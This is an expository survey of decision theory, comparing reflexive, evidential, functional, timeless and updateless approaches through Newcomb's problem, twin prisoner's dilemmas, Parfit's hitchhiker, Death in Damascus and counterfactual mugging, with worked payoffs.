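Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense", since each player's choice seems to depend on the other's. His answer relies on Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Spohn looks for this cause in the players' decision situations, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions from which their acts result. An ordinary decision model describes the agent's decision situation but does not include it among the events that have causes and effects. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) develops a "reflexive" decision theory that includes it. The agent puts its present and future decision situations into its causal picture and asks what each of them causes besides the act itself.

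He illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. You will receive $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow, which would make you ill for a few hours. By the time you would drink it, the scan is over and drinking gains you nothing. But in the reflexive model, tonight's decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, so it is worth deciding to drink, provided that you won't reconsider once you have decided.

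Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If your decision to take one box comes early enough to cause both the prediction and the act, even a causal reasoner should decide to take one box. One objection is that you only hear about the boxes when you are standing in front of them. Spohn replies that you may have been committed all along without having thought about it, much as you had a view on whether polar bears live in Africa before anyone asked. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

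The prisoner's dilemma is harder for Spohn than Newcomb's problem. In Spohn and colleagues' version, two criminals with a long career together had plenty of time to form interdependent beliefs before the police separated them, which gives the correlation an ordinary explanation. In Newcomb's problem the early decision causes the prediction, but here neither criminal's decision causes the other's. Their shared history, which is already over, causes both. Spohn says the players are free to maintain the entanglement and cooperate, or to break it and defect, but a causal reasoner would still break it.

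### Cooperating with distant strangers

Oesterheld doubts that correlations are often strong enough to matter on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He instead applies superrationality to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain vast numbers of agents who will never interact. Some of them presumably think about cooperation much as we do. If they also care about what happens far away, they can benefit one another through what each does locally.

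Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where you live. You can add 1 more unit of value by your own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who care about other things, such as art and science. One of these agents, who cares mainly about art, could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of what she values. If each of you can produce 100 units for the other, then on the evidential view helping her is worthwhile when your choice to help raises the probability that she helps you by more than 1 percentage point.

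Oesterheld argues that an agent can combine the same way of making decisions with almost any values. This responds to the objection that we correlate only with close copies, who share our values and so have nothing to trade. The reasons for the decision do have to match. A player called Dennis can't make everyone favour him by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because another player, Dana, would by the same reasoning exempt herself instead. Cooperating for superrational reasons also gives you no evidence about what people who dismiss superrationality will do.

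He responds to the objection that the correlations are too weak by supposing that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, but a billion others are each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we can then expect 10 million more cooperators. He distinguishes this from gambling on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. If each of a million balls has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, you can be confident that quite a few are blue. However, the comparison requires the uncertainties to be mostly independent. If all the correlations depend on one doubtful assumption about how distant minds reason, they may all be absent together.

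Some agents might instead be more likely to defect if we cooperate. Oesterheld finds this implausible as a general pattern, since learning that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated would normally raise your estimate of how many others do. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited. Three agents cannot each be perfectly negatively correlated with the other two, because if A does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A does the same as C. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs among *n* agents cannot fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), though it can rise to 1/4. An agent's covariances with all the others therefore sum, on average, to at least −1/4 however many agents there are, while the largest possible positive sum grows with *n*.

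*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends dependency equilibria to games whose players are uncertain about one another. If the players treat their choices as independent and their benefits add up, each acts locally to serve only its own values. The paper proves that any outcome that is better for every player than this one is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation between distant agents is therefore consistent with evidential reasoning, but the proof doesn't establish that real agents are correlated.

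### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The best-known objection to evidential decision theory involves a correlation that an agent apparently ought to ignore. Imagine that smoking is pleasant and harmless, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a craving to smoke. Here are the numbers for 1,000 imaginary people, half of whom have the lesion:

| | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
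|---|---|---|
| Feel the craving | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Don't feel it | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

Suppose smoking is worth 1 unit, cancer is worth −100, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer. In the whole population, 74% of smokers and 26% of abstainers get cancer, so smoking has an evidential value of 1 − 74 = −73 and abstaining has a value of −26. The evidential reasoner therefore seems bound to give up a harmless pleasure, although abstaining can't remove a lesion. Lewis called this kind of reasoning "managing the news".

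According to the tickle defence, the reasoner is using the wrong row. If you feel the craving (the "tickle"), your chance of having the lesion is 90% whether or not you smoke, so smoking is worth −89 and abstaining −90. If you don't feel it, the values are −9 and −10. In both cases you should smoke, as causal decision theory recommends. Once you know whether you have the craving, your act gives you no further evidence about the lesion, just as a player's reply gave no further evidence after the postal worker's report.

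The defence fails if you can't tell which row you are in. Carlsmith mentions a version in which the lesion makes an agent value smoking, but the agent doesn't know its own values even as it acts on them. He thinks evidential decision theory does give the wrong advice in that version. The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to cover such cases by arguing that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires has a "metatickle", which makes its act uninformative about the cause. Eells's argument would lead an evidential reasoner to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

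Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought a theory of rational choice should also advise people who know themselves less well.

### Huttegger on deliberation

Eells did not make clear how an agent would arrive at its metatickle. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, addresses this by modelling deliberation as a process in time. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better only while the probability that the million is there if you take one box exceeds the probability that it is there if you take both by more than 0.001. A gap of 0.001 corresponds to the threshold of 0.5005 for the match probability. Huttegger's example begins with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8.

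The philosopher Brian Skyrms had modelled an agent that becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently looks better. As it grows more certain what it will do, its act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction, so the gap shrinks. The agent becomes more confident of taking one box until the gap reaches 0.001, when the acts have equal value and deliberation stops. Suppose the gap is 3.2*t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the agent's probability of taking both boxes. Starting from *t* = 0.5, the agent stops at a *t* of about 0.0003, almost sure it will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

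Huttegger objects that a tie is no reason to stop thinking, because the act is still correlated with the prediction and the agent may have more to learn about itself. In his model, self-examination keeps narrowing the gap whichever choice the agent currently favours. Once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and the agent becomes certain that it will take both, even if it leaned towards one box at first.

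The result holds only for an agent that acts with what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses. If you think the predictor knows something about how you choose that you can't discover, the gap may remain and you may still take one box. Huttegger finds this position uncomfortable because it means believing that hidden factors help determine what you do. He replies to Lewis that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that people can't always meet the demands of causal decision theory either.

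### Does noticing your inclination break the link with a copy?

The same argument could undermine cooperation between twins, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. He held that by the end of deliberation, you can predict the other prisoner's choice from your own preference nearly as well as you could after acting. Suppose you notice that you are inclined to cooperate, and that you and your copy each follow that inclination 95% of the time, with independent lapses. The copy then has a 95% chance of cooperating whatever you do, so cooperating is worth 2.85 points, defecting is worth 4.8, and you should defect. Your copy will reason the same way, and you will each get 1 point.

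If self-observation always removed the correlation, there would also be much less reason to prefer evidential decision theory. Carlsmith says he is interested in the theory largely because it recommends taking one box and cooperating with twins, and it would then recommend neither.

The opposite answer is that a deterministic copy with the same input matches both your inclination and your final act. If noticing the inclination makes you defect, it makes the copy defect too, so cooperating is still worth 3 and defecting 1. Oesterheld holds that this correlation differs in kind from the one in the lesion case. A gene pushes a decision one way from outside, whereas two copies agree because they carry out the same reasoning. Spohn would say that your decision situation is itself the common cause, and he illustrates the difference with a third smoking story, in which the desire to smoke itself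 causes cancer. You would then gain nothing by noticing the desire and indulging it, and a rational person would avoid having it.

The two answers assume different things about how you might act against your inclination. Jeffrey's argument works if the cause would be private, such as a slip of the hand, but fails if it would be a second thought that your copy would also have. Suppose you are inclined to cooperate and very unlikely to do otherwise, and let *f* be the chance that your copy defects if you defect. Cooperating is worth about 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4*f*, so you should cooperate if *f* is more than 1/2. For an exact deterministic copy with the same input, *f* is 1, while for a near-copy *f* depends on whether the differences between you affect your second thoughts.

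## The logical view, on which you choose what your procedure outputs

On the logical view, which covers a family of related theories, an agent should ask what would follow if the procedure it is now running returned one output rather than another. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents this as the principle that unites the family. Two copies that reach the same decision by the same reasoning are like two pocket calculators showing the same answer to the same sum. This agreement is what matters on the logical view, whereas the causal view disregards it and the evidential view treats it as one correlation among many.

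### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) starts from a gap in ordinary causal graphs, diagrams in which nodes stand for facts and arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose that a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both machines down to the transistors, but you haven't worked out the answer. Someone reliable tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each equally likely.

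In an ordinary causal graph, the two screens are correlated only through the machines' shared past, such as the factory that made them. Once you know the full state of both machines, learning more about that past doesn't help you predict the screens, so the graph treats your remaining uncertainty as two independent coin tosses. This implies a one-half chance that the screens will disagree, although two working calculators can't disagree. Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. You can then infer the result from one screen and use it to predict the other. The node represents your ignorance of something that follows from facts you already know, and Yudkowsky does not claim that an abstract number physically affects the machines.

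*Functional Decision Theory* calls this relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, so their results agree. If one calculator adds 6,288 and 1,048 and shows 7,336, you can be fairly sure another will too. Ordinary causation is a special case, since a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would write something else if the answer were different. A coincidental match does not count, because if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo.

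The two systems don't need a common history either, because distant species could independently discover arithmetic or arrive at the same decision theory. Here the logical view differs from Barnett's policy-based theory, which gave two agents no reason to cooperate if their designers had independently written the same algorithm.

Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has only one result. A copy that receives a different input runs the same algorithm but carries out a different computation, so its output may differ.

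### The rule

To apply this to a choice, the agent puts a node for the output of its own decision procedure into its graph. Arrows run from that node to everything that depends on the output, such as its own act, its twin's act or a predictor's forecast. Functional decision theory (FDT) then gives each act *a* the value

U(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)) × u(*o*)

and recommends the act with the highest value. The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and the other symbols mean the following:

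- u(*o*) is how good the outcome is.
- P is the agent's set of probabilities.
- G is its graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence.
- *x* is what the agent has observed.
- FDT(P, G, *x*) is the node for the output of the procedure when it runs on this information.
- "do" means setting that node to *a* and following the arrows forward, without changing anything that does not depend on it.

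In the same notation, the causal rule uses do(Act = *a*), which changes what the agent's body does but not what its twin does. The evidential rule has no "do" and conditions on the act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action" to distinguish FDT from the causal view.

The definition is circular in that the procedure uses a graph containing a node for the procedure's own output. This circularity is harmless because the agent needs only a name for the output, not its value. A program can also contain a complete description of itself.

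Timeless decision theory already had the central idea of working out which output of this very computation leads to the best result and returning it. According to Arbital, it is a special case in which some nodes of a standard causal graph stand for logical facts, and such a graph probably can't represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses a version based on graphs and one based on proof search. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that chooses a whole policy instead of a single act, but the formula above is enough for the cases below.

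### Exact twins

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an FDT agent facing an exact copy with the same input reasons as follows.

1. The output of this procedure on this input determines both my move and my twin's.
2. If the output is "cooperate", we both cooperate and I get 3.
3. If the output is "defect", we both defect and I get 1.
4. The output is therefore "cooperate".

The dominance argument depends on the payoffs of 5 and 0, but the calculation never uses them, because they would require the same computation to have two different results. *Functional Decision Theory* compares imagining that the agent's move changes and the twin's doesn't to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the true sum remains 7,336. It adds that every way of imagining alternative acts has its own notion of dominance, so appealing to dominance can't settle which way is right.

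Noticing its own inclination also makes no difference to the agent's choice. An agent that is almost sure it will cooperate still considers what would happen if its procedure returned "defect", and in that case its twin would defect too. The method works even if the agent is certain it will cooperate, because it sets the node for its procedure's output to each value in turn and never has to divide by the probability of the act, which would be zero for defecting.

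*Operationalizing FDT* (2026), an online post, describes a case in which someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press a button, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. A causal reasoner expects pressing to leave it $1 worse off, whether it thinks both of the other copies will press or neither will. Pressing would help only if exactly one of the other two pressed, which can't happen with identical copies. So causal reasoners do not press, and get nothing. An FDT agent values pressing at $997 and not pressing at $0.

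### Parfit's hitchhiker

The evidential rule also recommends cooperating with an exact twin, but a problem named after Derek Parfit separates FDT from both older views. You are dying in the desert when a selfish driver offers you a lift into town if you will pay her once you get there. She can't enforce the deal, but she is very good at telling whether you will keep it. In *Operationalizing FDT*, rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1.

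Once in town, a causal reasoner sees that paying costs 1 and gains it nothing. An evidential reasoner already knows it is in town, so it expects 999 if it pays and 1,000 if it doesn't. Neither would pay, so a driver who foresees this leaves both in the desert with 0.

The FDT agent considers what its procedure outputs on the input "I am in town". The driver's forecast depends on that output. If the output is "pay", she forecasts payment and rescues the agent, which ends up with 1,000 − 1 = 999. If it is "refuse", she drives on and the agent gets 0. The agent therefore pays, even when it is already in town and could walk away.

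Paying can be better even if the driver sometimes predicts wrongly. If she is right with probability *p*, whether the agent would pay or refuse, then paying has an expected value of 999*p* and refusing has an expected value of 1,000(1 − *p*). Paying is better whenever *p* is above a threshold just over one half. At 99% accuracy, the expected values are about 989 for paying and 10 for refusing.

In FDT, an agent standing in town still considers the world in which it never got there, because it uses its observation to identify which node to set, not to rule that world out. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that the hitchhiker's problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Paying the driver corresponds to leaving behind $1,000 that you can see, after the predictor has already filled the other box. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes.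 Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference comes from framing, or from the moral overtones of betraying someone who saved your life. A causal theorist could instead treat the equivalence as a reason not to pay.

A blackmail case shows more clearly what an agent can lose by following FDT. A blackmailer starts a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless you pay her $1,000, but she starts it only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose that, with probability *e*, she wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse will pay. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000,000*e* on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing whenever *e* is below 0.001. If *e* is 0.0009, an FDT agent refuses even after it has been blackmailed, and loses $1,000,000 when it could have paid $1,000. It refuses because that policy costs only $900 on average over all the cases it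 might have faced. Schwarz's objection to refusing blackmail is most persuasive in this case.

### Death in Damascus

In a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, a perfect predictor, decided yesterday where to look for you. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sets the value of surviving at $1,000.

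A causal reasoner has trouble settling on either choice. If you are 90% sure that you will stay, you are also 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Since your choice can't affect where he is, staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899. But as you become more inclined to flee, you expect to find Death in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. Joyce proposes that you keep adjusting how sure you are that you will stay until the acts have equal value, which happens at 50.05%. Either act is then permissible, so a causal reasoner may pay $1 to flee to Aleppo and die there.

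For an FDT agent, the output of its procedure determines both where it goes and where Death goes. If the output is "stay", the agent dies in Damascus and gets 0. If the output is "flee", the agent dies in Aleppo and gets −1. The agent therefore stays, as an evidential reasoner would.

In Arif Ahmed's variant, fleeing is free, and for $1 you can buy a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Letting the coin choose your city gives you an even chance of survival, which is worth 499 after subtracting the coin's price. A causal reasoner calculates that at least one city already offers at least an even chance of survival, so it doesn't buy the coin, and it dies. An FDT agent compares 499 with 0 and buys the coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that an agent following some other version of causal decision theory might buy it too.

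That paper therefore adds a case aimed at every standard version. In it, you can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth 500 because you get to speak with the gods, and surviving is worth −1. Wherever Death has decided to go, you would do better in either city than on Olympus, so climbing is dominated. Causal reasoners go to one of the cities and get 0, while FDT agents climb and get 500.

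### Where the evidential rule gives different advice

In the smoking lesion case, an FDT agent smokes, because whether it has the lesion does not depend on what its procedure outputs. The tickle defence can lead an evidential reasoner to smoke as well, so both papers on FDT rely more on XOR blackmail, a case the defence doesn't cover. In this case, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An accurate, honest predictor has found out whether the rumour is true and sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She explains that she sent it because either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay.

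Once you have the letter, paying is certain evidence that the house is sound, so an evidential reasoner pays. Knowing yourself better doesn't change this, because the evidence comes from the letter and not from a hidden urge. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If *q* is the probability of termites, someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000*q* on average. Someone who would pay loses that amount plus $1,000(1 − *q*), because they get the letter whenever the house is sound. The FDT agent's graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the letter but none to the termites, so the agent refuses. A causal reasoner also refuses.

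### Which agent does better

With accurate predictors, followers of the three theories get these payoffs:

| | Causal | Evidential | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twins | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | 0 | 0 | 999 |
| Death in Damascus | 0 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The random coin | 0 | 499 | 499 |
| Mount Olympus | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| XOR blackmail, sound house | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

The causal and evidential rules each beat the other on some problems, so comparing payoffs could not settle which was better. FDT does at least as well as both in every row, without committing in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which it does worse than a rival. They also argue that a rational agent should never expect free information to harm it, whereas an evidential reasoner would pay not to see what is in Newcomb's boxes.

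Yudkowsky also argues that a causal reasoner facing an empty box holds a belief that would fail a test. It believes that taking only that box would have left it with nothing, but if it tried taking one box out of curiosity, a good predictor would have foreseen this and filled the box. He also gives the causal theorist's reply that in a proper test, some outside force unknown to the predictor would press the button for one box, and the box would then be empty. The experiment can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about what counts as trying the other act.

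The comparison also depends on where the problem starts. The table includes the desert in the hitchhiker's problem, so the FDT agent gets credit for the rescue. If both agents started in town, the causal reasoner would leave with 1,000 and the FDT agent with 999. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes this kind of choice explicit. He scores a theory by what would happen if someone imposed it on a whole population, for instance through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by that measure is Sjölander's own "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

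The restriction to fair problems is also hard to make precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent is always punished, while a causal reasoner may not be. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the FDT agent with a causal reasoner who is punished for acting as its own copy does, but they have no general method for translating a problem from one theory to another.

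A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier summary of Yudkowsky's theory, found a different difficulty. Suppose you submit a program to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. The other players follow timeless decision theory. Each knows which program you submitted and has an even chance of meeting your program or another timeless player. If you submit a causal program, which defects, a timeless player expects 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates and your program gets 6. A timeless program would have got 5. The reply was that the theory was not designed for this class of problem, because the other players respond to how your program decides and not only to what it does.

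*Cheating Death in Damascus* also considers a case from Joyce in which people who follow FDT may do worse than people who don't. You can shoot a despot, which is worth 10 if you hit him and −30 if you miss. One person in five has a lesion that makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Two-thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion, and the average result of shooting is about −17. FDT's output on given inputs is a mathematical fact that no lesion can change, so the lesion must influence people in some other way. In one version, an inborn urge sometimes overrides whatever FDT recommends. When it doesn't, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it.

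The paper concedes that people who shoot may be worse off on average than people who don't, but attributes this to factors the theory can't affect. Lewis defended causal reasoners in Newcomb's problem in much the same way.

### The logical do-operator

The "do" in FDT's formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, and *Operationalizing FDT* explains why it needs changing. In a causal graph, setting a node means cutting the arrows into it and giving it a value. Making the agent also forget its observations of later nodes would change nothing, because it can't yet have observed the effects of its act. In the hitchhiker's logical graph, however, "I am in town" depends on "my procedure pays", and the agent may already have observed that it is in town. If it keeps that observation, it compares 999 with 1,000 and refuses to pay.

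The post therefore proposes a logical do-operator with three steps.

1. Cut the arrows leading into the node for the procedure's output.
2. Forget any observation of the nodes downstream of it.
3. Condition on the node having the value under consideration.

The first two steps are independent of each other, which gives four possible rules. Their verdicts on the hitchhiker are:

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget them |
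|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Refuses | Pays |
| Leave the incoming arrows | Refuses (the evidential rule) | Pays |

Only forgetting leads the agent to pay, and the post leaves open whether the agent should also cut the arrows. Suppose that early in life you found a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, even though burning money doesn't affect whether you die. If you leave the arrows, you burn the money because doing so is still good news, whereas if you cut them, burning it is pointless. Leaving the arrows also seems more likely to support cooperation with distant strangers. The post questions whether you could ever find such a proof if there were no real dependence between burning the money and dying.

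The agent needs a graph before it can use the operator. The post suggests inferring the arrows from the agent's probabilities, by checking which facts still carry information about one another once others are known. This fails for facts the agent already knows, because learning something else can't change a probability of 1. The agent could instead return to an earlier state of knowledge, or count two facts as related when their shortest proofs share parts.

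An agent counts its copies twice if it considers a world more probable because that world contains more copies of the agent, and then credits its decision with what all those copies do. In the post, the agent avoids this by never updating its beliefs on observations.

Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to calculate the probabilities in their formula. They agree that finding the right graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The method in *Operationalizing FDT* solves this problem only partly, because it starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and revises that guess until it fits the agent's probabilities.

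## The updateless view, on which you choose one policy for every copy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) does not use a graph of what depends on what. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) to combine ideas from discussions on the online forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was still unpublished at the time. UDT agents cooperate with exact copies and pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, as FDT agents do. The later version also specifies how copies with different information should coordinate.

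### An algorithm that knows its own code

In Dai's thought experiment, you are the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code S and an input X, a string containing all your memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. You can't find the answer by running S, because the question is what S should be. Dai instead considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than some other output Z.

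If your decision procedure S returns Y rather than Z on input X, the most direct consequence is that every program that calls S with X runs differently from then on. The choice also has logical consequences through separate programs that compute the same function as S, as in FDT's subjunctive dependence. Dai treats the physical universe as one large program that calls S wherever a copy of you makes a decision, so choosing an output means choosing how that program runs.

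McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule of the original version, UDT1, as

EU(*Y*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*)

The sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the programs the agent cares about, and U(*E*) is how good a history is. M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that *E* would be the history if S returned *Y* on input *X*. The agent returns the output *Y* with the highest sum. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how to build it. M has the same role as the graph in FDT.

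The agent never updates its probabilities on *X*, so the theory is called updateless. As in FDT, the input only identifies which output the agent is choosing. In ordinary cases, the agent still acts as it would if it updated. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent states the probability of red before each draw, earning more for accurate forecasts. After one red ball, the best forecast is 4/9, as it is for an agent that updates. The agent's output on the input "one red ball so far" matters only in runs that begin with a red ball, and in those runs the next ball is red four times in nine. The other runs add the same amount to the value of every forecast, so they can't affect the choice.

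### Two copies with different labels

UDT1 chooses one output at a time, and in 2010 Dai found a problem where this fails. Omega, a trustworthy and highly accurate predictor used in many of these thought experiments, tells you that it has just copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

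Suppose you are copy 1. To evaluate A, you have to know what returning A on input 1 implies about what S returns on input 2.

- If it implies that copy 2 also returns A, then by symmetry your returning B implies that copy 2 returns B. Both options are worth nothing.
- If it implies that copy 2 returns B, then by symmetry your returning B implies that copy 2 returns A. Both options are worth $10, so you might as well return A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, and you both get nothing.

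A UDT1 agent could still win if its mathematical intuition happened to include the belief that copy 2 will return B, but the rule doesn't supply that belief.

Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares whole policies. Here there are four:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same procedure, so they break the tie the same way, say in favour of "A on 1, B on 2". Only then does each copy look up its own number in the policy and act on it. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the policy *f* with the highest value of

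EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

and returns *f*(*X*). The calculation doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the result never has to repeat it.

UDT1 can also go wrong when the copies need to match. In an example from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again after hearing that this is its second try. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it gives probability *r* to having chosen red the other time, red is worth 5*r* and green is worth 10(1 − *r*), so UDT1 can choose red whenever *r* is above 2/3. UDT1.1 compares "green, green" with "red, red" and chooses green. If the agent couldn't tell the two tries apart, UDT1 would also choose green, because a single output would determine both choices.

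Comparing whole policies takes much more computation than comparing single acts. An agent with two possible acts and *n* possible inputs has 2ⁿ policies to compare, which is more than a million when *n* is 20.

### A thousand numbered agents

A recent example shows what UDT1.1 requires of an individual copy. A thousand identical, deterministic agents can't communicate, and each cares only about its own money. Each can volunteer by paying $1. If at least one does, every agent who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000, but volunteers never get anything. If all the agents have the same observations, either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none do and they get nothing, so they should not volunteer.

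loops (2026), in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, gives each agent a serial number from 1 to 1,000, which it knows when it chooses. According to loops, causal and evidential reasoners still don't volunteer, and an FDT agent that evaluates single acts probably doesn't either. An agent that evaluates policies can choose one under which a single number volunteers. Before it takes its own number into account, that policy is worth

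(999 × $1,000,000 − $1) / 1,000 = $998,999.999

Every further volunteer would lower this by about $1,000. Using the numbers is also better than randomising. If the agents had no numbers but could randomise, their best policy would be for each to volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%, which is worth roughly $992,100. Sometimes several would volunteer, and about once in a thousand times nobody would.

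A thousand policies tie for best, one for each possible volunteer, so the agents also need a shared way to break ties. If each agent instead picked one of these policies independently at random, it would volunteer only if it picked its own number. The chance that nobody volunteered would then be about 37%, and the expected payoff would fall to about $631,000. Agents with the same general theory but different code could run into this problem, since one might favour the lowest number and another the highest. A commenter doubted whether a good decision theory should require agents to pick one option for no reason when they could toss a coin.

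If the shared rule selects number 1, agent 1 pays $1 and gets nothing while the others become millionaires. The updateless view ranks policies by their average payoff over the numbers an agent might have had, so it doesn't matter how unequal the result is. An agent that doesn't know its number would want everyone, including itself, to reason this way. But a causal reasoner that already knows it is number 1 has no such reason to adopt the view, because doing so would cost it $1. If it declines, the other 999 agents get nothing.

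### Counterfactual mugging

Unlike the volunteer's dollar, the payment in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) benefits nobody in the actual world. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid $100 had the coin landed tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for the $100. You first learn of this arrangement when Omega tells you that the coin landed tails.

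A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent still gives heads a probability of ½ after it learns that the coin landed tails. It chooses the output of its procedure on the input "tails, and Omega wants $100", and Omega's prediction in the heads case depends on that output, so the agent pays. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *p*, paying is worth 5,000*p* − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *p*), so paying is better whenever *p* is above 0.505.

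To favour paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent only has to disregard observations that depend on its output. In counterfactual mugging, it has to disregard its observation of how the coin landed, even though its output has no effect on the coin.

Causal and evidential reasoners refuse to pay once they know the coin landed tails, but either would commit to paying if asked early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an overview on LessWrong, treats Omega as predicting the agent's choice with a copy of the agent made at a certain time. A causal reasoner would commit only before that time, while an evidential reasoner would commit at any time before learning how the coin landed. Both might also pay if they thought they could be the copy.

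The obvious objection is that the agent gives up $100 for the sake of a world it knows isn't real. Nesov says that paying seems absurd from your current position. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, so you can't tell yourself that another version of you is getting the $10,000.

cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, replies that an updateless agent doesn't treat either world as the one it is in. It gives each world a weight that never changes, works out what its decision implies in both, and adds up the results. That explains why the agent pays, but the objector is asking why anyone should reason like this. Commenters on Nesov's post offer an argument: beforehand, you would want to be the sort of person who pays when the coin lands tails, and being that sort of person means paying when it does. By Schwarz's distinction,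 though, wanting to have a disposition doesn't show that each act it leads to is rational.

Another commenter describes a more ordinary case. A lottery company comes to your door while you are out, with two tickets left at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. People in the discussion thought you should pay him back, since the ticket was worth about $5,000 when he bought it. But the case differs from Omega's because Bob is a friend and paying him encourages him to do you similar favours, whereas you will never see Omega again.

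A symmetrical version of the problem gives a stronger argument for caring about what happens in the other world. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases ends up $9,900 richer either way, and someone who would refuse in both gets nothing. However, an agent that updates could also pay here, because it can expect to reason the same way about heads as about tails, which makes paying good evidence that Omega will reward it in the actual world. The one-sided version offers no reward in the world where you pay, so the argument doesn't apply there without a further premise.

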